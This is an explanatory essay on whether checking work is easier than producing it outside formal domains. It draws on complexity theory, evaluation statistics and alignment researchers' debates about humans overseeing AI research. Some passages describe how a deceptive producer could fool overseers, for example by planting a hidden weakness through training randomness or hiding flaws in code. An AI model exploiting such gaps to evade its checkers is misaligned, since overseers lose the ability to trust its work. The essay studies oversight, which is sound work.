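# Is Verification Easier Than Generation Outside Formal Domains?

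## What is being claimed, and how it can be tested

Generation means producing something, and verification means deciding whether something that already exists is correct or good enough. A student who writes an essay on the causes of the First World War is generating, and the teacher who reads it and decides whether it deserves a pass is verifying. Many people in computer science, and lately in artificial intelligence (AI), believe that the teacher has the easier job and that verification is easier than generation in most kinds of work.

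Verification is plainly easier than generation for some kinds of problem. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. Sudoku is a small formal domain, meaning a field where a mechanical procedure settles whether an answer is right. The procedure here is to check that every row, column and box contains each digit once. John D. Cook gives two more examples in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Nobody can in practice recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product, but anyone who has the primes can confirm them in a split second. A student can also guess a solution to a differential equation and then check it by substituting it into the equation.

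Essays, legal briefs, research papers and moral judgments come with no such procedure. Whether checking is still easier than producing there is an open question, and much of AI development depends on the answer. Developers train models partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the scoring. But *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), citing a study of ChatGPT use, reports that 56.4% of real use is open-ended (fiction, advice, explanations and so on), where a person or a model has to judge the result. Human judges are expensive, and *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that a scoring model trained on their ratings may give little signal in areas where AI models outperform people. The same problem is more acute in oversight, where an engineer who approves a design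 that no engineer could have produced has to assume that checking it is easier than producing it.

### Why P versus NP does not settle it

The usual starting point is P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* illustrates the difference with a housing office that must pick 100 students out of 400 for a dormitory, given a list of pairs who cannot live together. A clerk can check a proposed selection by comparing its 4,950 pairs with the list. Finding a valid selection by trying them all is hopeless, because there are more possible selections than atoms in the known universe. The open question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem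 whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it cannot. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of this conjecture in November 2026. P versus NP itself was still open on December 3, when Lance Fortnow reviewed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

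A proof that P and NP differ would imply nothing directly about essays or verdicts, because a problem is in NP only if it has a fast and exact checking procedure. In *The P versus NP Problem*, the official statement of the problem, Stephen Cook (2022), who posed it, writes that procedure as a relation R(w, y): the answer to question w is yes exactly when some reasonably short y passes the check R. Nobody has such a relation for essays. Outside formal domains, the whole question is whether an efficient algorithm can recognize a good result. Cook writes that a fast method for NP problems could help people design airplane wings, form physical theories or even compose music, to the extent that someone can find such an algorithm.

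In his 2006 blog post *Reasons to believe*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the best-known attempt to extend the idea further. He argued that if P equaled NP, everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart, and everyone who could follow a step-by-step argument would be Gauss. A reader asked whether finding a group of mutual friends in a network is as rich as creativity in general. Aaronson replied that it is as rich as any creativity whose results a computer can quickly check, and agreed that Mozart was "a tougher sell" than Gauss. I think that concession gives up most of the argument's scope.

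There are two further reasons for caution. First, P versus NP concerns how effort grows as problems get larger, which may not match what is practical. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, or differ from NP while existing software solves the problems people care about well. Second, the easy check works only when there is a solution to show. John D. Cook notes that it is typically harder to certify that there is none, since "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?" A lawyer who declares a contract free of loopholes faces the same difficulty.

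Even a proof checker checks only the statement it is given. Gasarch (2026) makes this point in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* about Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. He worries more that people will translate a theorem into Lean's language incorrectly than that Lean has bugs. If they do, Lean may verify a different theorem from the one they meant.

### Three meanings of "easier"

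People who call checking easier may mean that it takes less time, that it produces fewer errors, or that someone with less skill can do it. These often go together, as in Sudoku, but not always. For example, a historian might write a page containing fifty dates from memory in half an hour. A careful person without the historian's training could check the dates in a library, probably with fewer mistakes than the historian made, but the job might take all day.

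A real case from October 2026 splits them differently. OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, so a computer could confirm the logic quickly and with very little risk of error. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Running Lean takes hardly any mathematical skill, but following the argument required more than a specialist in the field could manage alone on the first evening.

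So a claim that "verification is easier" needs a second half: easier for whom, and measured how?

### A formula for the gap

The generation-verification gap is the amount by which checking is cheaper, more accurate or less demanding of skill than producing. For AI models, researchers have turned the accuracy part into something they can measure. Motwani and colleagues start from a quality score Q between 0 and 1 for each draft. Let G be the expected quality of a single draft from the model. Now have the model write N drafts for the same request, rank them, and hand over the one it ranks first. Let V(N) be the expected quality of that chosen draft. Then

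gap = V(N) − G

If single drafts average 0.50 and the model's pick from eight averages 0.58, the gap is 0.08. A positive gap means the model can select drafts that are better than the ones it typically produces.

Suppose a judge chooses between two drafts that differ in quality by d, and picks the better one with probability q. The better draft is d/2 above the pair's average and the worse one is d/2 below, so the expected gain, or gap, is d × (q − ½). Motwani and colleagues prove more generally that the gap equals the average difference in quality between drafts, multiplied by the judge's ranking skill above chance, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If drafts differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 75% of the time, regardless of the size of the difference, the gap is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. It would be 0.10 for a perfect judge, zero for a coin flip, and negative for a judge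 who tends to prefer the worse draft.

The gap can be small even when the judge is good, because choosing among drafts of about equal quality gains little. Song and colleagues define the gap as the quality of a model's output after filtering by a checker minus the quality before. They noticed that this difference is also small when the model has little room to improve. A model that is already right 99% of the time, for example, can gain at most one percentage point. They therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement.

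Papers use the name "generation-verification gap" for different quantities. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses it much as above, for answers that are simply right or wrong. The gap is positive when the selected answer is right more often than a single attempt. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses it for the share of questions where at least one attempt is right minus the share where the checker selects a right one. Suppose a model is right on 40% of single attempts and produces at least one right answer in ten tries on 90% of questions, and the checker selects a right one on 60%. The gap is 20 points by the first definition, which measures how much the checker helps, and 30 points by the second, which measures how often the checker misses a right answer that was available.

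The formula also covers only the "fewer errors" sense of easier, not the effort involved. Motwani and colleagues have the model compare every pair of drafts, which for eight drafts means 28 comparisons on top of the writing, so the gap can be positive even when checking takes more work than writing. A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't specify where Q comes from. In mathematics it comes from an independent answer key, but for their test on short stories, Motwani and colleagues took it from a stronger AI model. If the stronger and weaker models both overrate ornate prose, the gap will be positive even if the chosen stories are no better.

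### What a pass is worth

In practice, a checker often has to accept or reject a single piece of work rather than choose among drafts. The main question is then how far to trust a pass, which depends on three numbers: the share of incoming work that is good, how often the checker passes good work, and how often it passes bad work.

A checker that passes 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones can still approve more bad drafts than good ones. If 200 of 1,000 drafts are good, it passes 180 good drafts and 240 bad ones, so 43% of what it approves is good, up from 20% of the original drafts. If it passed only 5% of the bad drafts, that figure would rise to 82%. With the original checker and a harder task, where only 20 of the 1,000 drafts are good, it would pass 18 good drafts and 294 bad ones, and only 6% of what it approved would be good.

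| Drafts that are good | Good drafts passed | Bad drafts passed | Share of passed drafts that are good | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% | 74% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% | 94% |
| 2% | 90% | 30% | 6% | 70% |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a checker's usefulness, as the last column shows. Between the first row and the third, accuracy falls only from 74% to 70%, but a pass becomes much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. On the hard batch, a checker that rejected everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for this by subtracting the score that a checker could get by always giving the more common verdict. They also note that the result depends on which wrong answers the checker sees. Almost any checker will reject "Banana" as the capital of France, but "London"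 is more likely to be accepted. A checker's 30% or 5% therefore depends on both the checker and the mistakes it is given, and it can change when those mistakes become more plausible.

### Agreement and correctness

To fill in a table like that, someone has to know which drafts are good. When there is no answer key, researchers often check whether the checkers agree instead. Agreement measures reliability, which is how consistently repeated or independent checks of the same work give the same verdict. Validity is how well the verdict tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy gives reliable but invalid readings.

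Raw agreement makes checkers look better than they are, because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of essays and agree on 80% of them. If each had passed 80% at random, they would still have agreed on about 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

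Krippendorff's alpha similarly compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for any number of raters and for missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can count a five-point difference as more serious than a one-point difference. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work rather than from differences between raters or noise. Some versions give a lower value when one rater marks every piece ten points lower than the rest do, while others measure only whether the raters' scores rise and fall together.

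Motwani and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.6 among expert judges of creative writing, which they call moderate. In their own study, three professional annotators compared pairs of stories and were unanimous on 70.8% of the comparisons. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since the annotators preferred one system's stories 70.5% of the time overall, and three people choosing independently at that rate would be unanimous in about 38% of cases.

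When there is a right answer, disagreement between checkers sets a minimum on their average error rate. If two checkers give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on 20% of the work, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must average at least 10%. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, because checkers can make the same mistakes. Two graders who both reward length will agree about long, empty essays, and two copies of one AI model may agree because they miss the same errors. To learn whether checkers are right, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the checkers' verdicts, such as errors they planted in the work beforehand, or what happened later when other people relied on it.

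## The view that checking is easier almost everywhere

The best-known defenders of this view work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They hope to hand much of their research to AI, which makes sense only if people can judge the results more easily than they can produce them. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks people want solved, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. By "easier" they meant that it takes less labor, less effort or fewer insights.

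They also named an exception: yes-or-no questions, whose answers give a checker almost nothing to work with. A client whose lawyer says "yes, the clause is enforceable" can check that only by researching the question again. They proposed asking for an explanation too, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. The client could then look up the cases the lawyer relied on.

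### Leike's case from everyday life

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a fuller case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He starts with P versus NP, then turns to sport. Spectators can tell who is winning and which plays are brilliant, though hardly any of them could play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones, including how nice they are to hold, without being able to build one. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. Leike argues that if assessment were no easier than the job itself, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

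Sport is weaker evidence than it looks, because people designed its rules and scoreboard so that others could judge the result, and nobody designed legal argument or housing policy that way. The argument about employers is better, but it shows only that assessments beat chance by enough to be worth their cost.

Leike's most important example is academic research. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. When two committees reviewed the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Leike calls this rate incredibly high, given that writing the papers took roughly a hundred times more effort than reviewing them.

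The difference in effort is real, but the agreement is less impressive once corrected for chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, two committees deciding at random would agree about 62% of the time, which would put Cohen's kappa for the actual committees at about 0.39. The committees could also agree without having chosen the best research. Leike partly concedes this when he limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

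He has another argument that doesn't depend on reviewers' scores. Suppose alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce. Then a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. Science does not seem to work like that, since researchers routinely adopt other people's ideas. But they have also adopted plenty of wrong ones, so the spread of an idea is stronger evidence that researchers can be persuaded than that they can recognize a correct idea.

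More recently, Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear way to measure success. He still expects that researchers can read and understand the work of an AI about as good at research as they are, because the work is in their own field. This is narrower than a general claim that checking is easier, because it assumes that the checkers are experts and that the AI isn't far ahead of them.

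### Christiano's stronger claim

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, goes further. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that people could not verify research proposals made by powerful AI systems. Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this doesn't fit practical experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He warned that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument.

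Christiano gave several examples when a reader asked for them. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize an important new concept without being able to come up with one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains existing observations far more easily than they could have invented it. Anyone who can run experiments on a new computer chip can find out whether it is good. He thought philosophy papers and ideas about alignment were also easier to evaluate than to produce, particularly if their authors had to justify them convincingly. He admitted, though, that the evidence there is less objective.

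Checking can be easier than generating and still be hard. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano's underlying intuition is closer to the stronger claim that checking is easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. One reply under the post was that this misses the point unless making a better object from scratch would also be easier than noticing the flaws. Another was that anyone can check whether a chair is comfortable more easily than they can build one.

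The replies are right that checking is easier than producing, but checking may still not be reliable enough. An economist might find six of the ten serious flaws in a pension reform in a week, when designing a better reform would have taken a year. If the government fixed those six, it could still adopt a reform with four serious flaws.

### Wei's verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, is more interested in what checking makes possible. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He sets five conditions:

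- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A checker can verify a solution in a few seconds.
- It can verify many solutions at the same time.
- Its verdicts follow the real quality of the solutions closely.
- It can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Under these conditions, each of the many small adjustments made in training carries a lot of information about what works. Wei's example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of a fixed size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by proposing solutions and testing them.

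A legal brief is much harder to check. Lawyers disagree about what makes one good, a careful reading takes far more than a few seconds, and one court's decision is a noisy measure of quality. By Wei's law, AI should be harder to train on briefs than on hexagons. Wei also says that checking is sometimes as hard as generating, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

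Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and AI has solved them. But he also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks would have struggled to become popular. So there is little record of how AI does on hard-to-verify tasks, which a test of the law would need.

Wei's most useful point for non-formal work is that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, as a teacher does by writing an answer key. *LLM verification* (2025) suggests splitting a check into parts, such as whether the citations in a legal memo are accurate or whether a tax return satisfies each rule. The preparation takes work, but one checklist can serve many pieces. If a lawyer spends 40 hours on a checklist and a firm uses it for 1,000 memos, it adds 2.4 minutes to each. The checklist saves the most time on parts such as citations, where it can spell out what to look for, but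 a memo can pass all of those checks and still give bad advice.

### The argument from search

All three men expect producing to be harder than checking because a producer has to search through many possibilities, while a checker has to judge only one.

Suppose a draft takes g hours to write and c hours to judge, and a share p of drafts are good. A producer who keeps writing and judging drafts until one is good will need 1/p drafts on average, so

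cost of producing = (g + c) / p

and the cost of checking is just c. If a draft takes ten hours to write and one to judge, and one in five is good, producing takes 55 hours on average and checking takes one. On these assumptions checking can never cost more than producing, because the producer has to do the checker's job at least once.

Real producers often avoid that job because they know where their material came from. A lawyer who writes a brief from cases she has read knows that they exist, but a stranger who receives the brief has to look up each one.

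The argument also depends on quality being visible in the finished product. A legal brief may be clear, accurate and well organized but omit the precedent that would have won the case. To rule that out, a reader has to search the case law, much as the author should have done. A minister could follow every step of the argument for a rent cap without learning that a housing allowance would have helped the same tenants at half the cost. Not having to search for a proposal gives the checker a clear advantage in judging whether one meets a visible standard, but that advantage shrinks when the checker must judge whether a better proposal exists.

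### Recognizing and comparing

Most people have failed to remember a name and then immediately recognized it in a list. According to psychologists' two-stage theory of memory, a person recalls something by searching memory for candidates and then recognizing the right one. Picking a name from a list skips the search, so there is one less step that can go wrong.

Recall can succeed where recognition fails, though. The psychologist Endel Tulving had people study pairs of words and then tested whether they recognized them. Sometimes they failed to recognize a word but could recall it later when shown its partner. More importantly, recognizing a studied word means matching it to a memory, which serves as an answer key. A lawyer who has read hundreds of leases may spot a missing clause in this way. Nobody has such a memory for a new constitutional question, so "recognizing" a good argument there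 means working out whether it is good. Christiano's mediocre computer scientist may be evidence that people can recognize good ideas they have never seen before, but to be sure, we would need to know how often the same person is impressed by bad new ideas.

People are very good at recognizing success when everyone knows what it looks like. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, although it was unclear how to write a formula that rewarded one. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. Paid contractors took three to five seconds per choice on average. The researchers found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them, and that the comparisons were just as useful for training.

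To turn choices into scores, they assumed that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B depends on the difference between the clips' total scores, rA and rB:

P(A preferred) = e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB)

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one clip scores one point higher than the other, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. A computer then finds the scores that best fit the choices people made, so the judges don't have to agree on what a seven out of ten means.

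A partner in a law firm could probably choose between two briefs in the same way, and more easily than she could give each a mark. But the better brief might still not be good enough, since both might rely on a repealed statute. Whoever compares policies also has to know the goal. The choice between a housing policy that lowers rents now and one that leads to more homes in ten years depends on how much future tenants count. In the robot experiments, the researchers dropped pairs of clips that people said they couldn't compare, but a government still has to choose when its options are hard to compare.

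### Judging by results

Critics, customers and voters judge work they could not do themselves. A diner can tell that soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. Leike describes where this kind of judgment stops working. People can judge a phone by using it, but they would need expensive laboratory equipment to know what is in a nutritional supplement. Without that equipment, they can only take the supplement and see how they feel, and the market is often full of poor products.

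A legal brief is harder to judge than the phone but easier than the supplement. The client finds out whether the case succeeded, but the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the brief was good. Voters may have an even harder time judging economic policy. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said he didn't know whether anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good.

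People seem to be good at telling when an outcome is bad for them, even if they have no idea how to get a better one. A tenant who can no longer afford the rent doesn't need training in economics to know that something has gone wrong. This may be the most secure part of the case, because people have direct knowledge of much of what hurts them. But to blame a policy, the tenant also has to know what the rent would have been without it. In a smaller example, Wentworth has often noticed a sore neck at his desk but had to investigate before he saw that the position of his chair and screen was causing it. He noticed the soreness only after he had bought the furniture.

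### When someone wants to mislead the judge

Everything so far also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the checker. Leike accepts that deception can make checking harder than generating. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is really yours, which forgers exploit. He also gives an example from AI research, in which someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model. A reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it in the code.

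Even ordinary code becomes much harder to check if the reviewer can't safely run it. Leike suggests that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a flaw that someone had hidden in it. Legal briefs and policy proposals often come from people with a strong interest in the decision, who may not lie but do choose what to leave out.

Leike proposes giving the judge help. In the talk, he pointed out that a bug is much easier to confirm when someone points to the line and explains the problem than to find unaided. Courts already use something similar. If opposing counsel says that a higher court has overturned a case cited in the brief, the judge can confirm it in minutes. AI assistants could similarly search for faults, and people would only have to check the ones the assistants reported. Leike acknowledged that the assistant might not find every fault, and that a central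 difficulty is knowing when to trust it.

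## The view that checking has no general advantage

John Wentworth thinks the belief that checking is easier comes from a biased sample of problems. People who spend time on P versus NP see many solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, such as passwords. But NP leaves out every problem whose solutions are hard to check. Wentworth sees this difficulty in his household goods, where he finds hidden flaws.

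Wentworth thinks most real problems are of that kind. His example, in the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, is choosing the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. He has no idea how to write down a test that only the best refrigerator would pass. A commenter replied that this has little to do with computing power, because nobody has said exactly what would count as a right answer. If Wentworth had a formula that quickly scored any refrigerator, he could score every model in the shop and buy the one with the highest score. The lack of a standard therefore makes both choosing and checking hard.

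Everyday experience may also be a biased sample. Wentworth argues that people prefer to outsource work they can check, which makes such work more profitable to sell. Someone who looks at products people buy successfully, such as phones, will therefore see many that are easy to check, and few of the jobs that nobody outsourced because nobody could have judged the result. One reply was that the easy cases are still the relevant ones, because they come from situations where people want to delegate. That is reasonable if the next job resembles the earlier ones, but a government that outsources the design of its pension system is doing something quite different from buying a phone.

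### A program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample is about computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print "hello" and stop. But checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program.

The proof starts by assuming that a perfect halting checker exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the result. If the checker's answer is "halts", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "loops forever", it stops. Either answer is wrong, so no perfect checker can exist. Running a program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

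Several commenters thought the comparison was unfair because the producer has to write only one program, while the checker has to be ready for any program. The "hello" program itself is as easy to check as it is to write. A fairer example would be a single object that is easier to make than to check. One commenter suggested multiplying two large primes and handing over only the product. The producer knows that the number has exactly two prime factors, but there is no known practical way for anyone else to confirm this without factoring it. If the producer also hands over the primes, the check becomes easy.

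### Asking for a clearer version

The main reply to Wentworth was that a checker doesn't have to judge every candidate. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.000001 inches. You could buy a precise instrument and define "tall" for a heap of loose grains, or you could ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program they can't follow.

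A simple version of this rule accepts only programs that contain no loops and never call themselves. These programs always halt, so the checker never accepts a bad one, though it rejects many good ones. It could also allow loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start, which is enough for most everyday computing. Many websites similarly let visitors format comments with a few simple marks but not with full web code, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary code is harmless.

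This is a good answer to the halting example, but it works only if some good candidates are also easy to check and the checker can detect when it hasn't understood one.

Most programs have a simpler version that does the same job, but a pension reform may have no simpler version whose value is easy to see, because that value depends on how people work and save over forty years. A government that sent back every reform whose effects it couldn't confirm might end up with no reform, or with one chosen because its benefits appear before the next election. Wentworth gives the example of a medical paper claiming that a certain protein mediates inflammation during skull surgery. He could look for signs of invented data or misused statistics, but the paper doesn't contain enough information for him to tell whether the result is right. Clearer writing wouldn't help much, because somebody would probably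 still have to repeat the experiment.

The other condition, that checkers notice when they haven't understood, may be harder to meet. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* pointed out that work is not very risky when reviewers are unsure about it, because they can reject it or ask for an explanation. It is dangerous when they are sure but have overlooked something, which the commenter thought was rare with good reviewers.

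Even expert readers can accept a flawed argument because they think they understand it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method failed. One step of the method swaps colors along two chains of regions. Each swap is safe on its own, but one can interfere with the other and leave two neighbors with the same color. Kempe's readers had no reason to ask for a clearer version, because they thought they had understood this one. They also had no proof-checking software, so they were judging an argument in prose, much as the reader of a legal brief does. Their job would have been harder still if Kempe had been trying to deceive them.

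But the same history suggests that checking a proof was easier than producing one. Finding the flaw took eleven years, while nobody had a correct proof until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed one with the help of a computer. Once Heawood had published his map, other mathematicians could confirm the error far more easily than they could have discovered it. So although Kempe's proof is good evidence that expert approval can be wrong for years, it gives little support to the claim that checking is as hard as producing. We also can't tell from one famous case how often experts make this mistake.

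Wentworth and his critics had a similar disagreement about research papers. He said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that if missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. A commenter replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. The commenter is right that a fair comparison holds both jobs to the same standard, but Wentworth's point still matters to anyone who needs a very low error rate.

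The commenter also asked for an example of a software security flaw that is still hard to recognize after someone points it out. In a contest for harmful code that looks innocent, laypeople could easily see the winning tricks once they were explained. Wentworth replied that the lack of examples is very weak evidence, because people would usually miss them. But people can look for less extreme cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. They can also settle an argument about software by carrying out the attack, while an argument about a pension reform is much harder to settle by direct test.

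### Many right answers

Producing an acceptable output is easiest when most outputs are acceptable. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, explain this with a producer who guesses at random and a checker who is always right. As in the argument from search, the average number of tries is one divided by the share of outputs that are acceptable. The producer therefore needs an average of a million guesses if one output in a million is acceptable, but only two if half are. They compare this to throwing darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be hard to locate.

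A checker often has to judge borderline cases that a producer can avoid. For example, a lawyer might assemble a valid lease from standard clauses in an hour, but need a day to decide whether a lease written by a layperson is valid. This weakens the argument from search. If nearly every draft is good, the producer can skip judging them, and judging someone else's draft may not take less time than writing one.

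If a question has only one right answer, a checker can always solve it and compare, so checking is never much harder than solving. This doesn't work for essay questions, which have many good answers. A teacher who writes an excellent essay on the causes of the First World War still doesn't know whether a student's very different essay deserves a pass.

An experiment by Chandak and colleagues shows how much a checker can gain from having an answer to compare with. They had the AI model DeepSeek V3 grade another model's answers to difficult mathematics problems, and measured its agreement with the correct grades on a scale that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.98 when DeepSeek was given the right answer and 0.72 when it wasn't. Essay graders can't get the same help, because nobody could write out every acceptable essay in advance.

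Having many right answers doesn't always make checking difficult, though. Half of all whole numbers are odd, so an odd number is easy to produce, but it is also easy to check by looking at the last digit. Checking becomes hard when the line between acceptable and unacceptable is unclear and candidates fall near it. Some producers have a reason to aim for that line. A builder working for a fixed price earns more by doing work that is only just good enough, so the client may see more borderline cases than chance would produce.

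### Buyers, experts and unseen faults

In everyday life, the checker is often a customer who knows much less than the producer. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth argues that people need some expertise of their own to tell real experts from confident people who have none. Anyone looking for a moral expert faces the same difficulty. A client who can't see that the work is bad also has no reason to ask for changes.

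In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), Wentworth gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who could probably cure cancer with a billion dollars if he knew whom to give it to. Thousands of people claim to know how, and Bezos can't tell which of them are right. But this is a problem of choosing a producer in advance, not of checking a finished product. Bezos could offer a prize for a cure and pay it only after clinical trials, without working out who the experts were. A president looking for someone to raise economic growth, another of Wentworth's examples, has a harder problem, because nobody can observe what growth would have been without the advice.

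Dan Luu writes in *Why is it so hard to buy things that work well?* that asking a different expert also often fails. It works best in fields with shared standards. Placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work. A second doctor may need less time to check a treatment than to treat the illness from scratch, but the check still requires a doctor's training.

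Even experts can miss a fault if they don't know what to look for. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works as promised, and he shares the plans online, never having thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Testing the generator's power output would not have revealed this risk.

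His historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly and did its damage over decades. This is less convincing than the generator example, because some people knew what to look for. Workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924, and the physician Alice Hamilton was among the experts who warned about it the next year. The failure was largely that others didn't act on the warnings.

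Sometimes everyone can see that a product has failed but not whose work was bad. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each does so 99% of the time, the product works only about 37% of the time. When it fails, the chance that any particular worker made a mistake is still only about 1.6%, so each worker learns very little about their own work from the failure.

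Wentworth also tested one of his everyday examples. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he had argued that a portable air conditioner had a major flaw because it used one hose instead of two. Buyers gave it an average of 4.7 stars, and only four of its 104 reviews were one-star. He predicted that a second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50%. His *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that the difference increased by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high.

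Wentworth then noticed that the room stayed much cooler than the outdoors even with the machine switched off. Compared with that baseline, the air conditioner on high cooled the room by 1.4°C with one hose and 2.8°C with two, close to the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he hadn't planned it beforehand. Some commenters were unconvinced that the product was bad, since one hose had already brought the room down to about 19°C on a hot day. Wentworth thought a hose costing about $20 was obviously worth adding to a machine costing $300 to $500. Measuring how much the second hose helped could not settle whether a buyer who was already comfortable should want it.

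## The view that it depends on the kind of task

On a third view, checking is much easier than producing in some kinds of work but not in others, and these differences matter more than any general rule. For example, Wentworth could test part of his claim about the air conditioner with a thermometer, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether a theory of justice is right.

### Carlsmith's three classes

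In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest class to evaluate is what he calls "number go up", where people agree on a measurement and mainly check whether it improved. For example, AI developers can measure how well a model predicts text from the internet.

"Normal science" is harder to evaluate. It includes physics, biology and, in Carlsmith's scheme, mathematics. A reviewer of an experiment asks whether the researchers ran it well, whether their interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. Reviewers can't answer these questions with a single number, but Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering them, because scientists keep testing ideas against new experimental data and people are decent at checking mathematics even without proof software. Fields without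 these advantages seem harder to judge, in his view. Economists, for instance, often can't run controlled experiments.

That leaves "conceptual research", which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He expects evaluation to be hardest here because disagreements are more widespread than in the sciences and harder to resolve.

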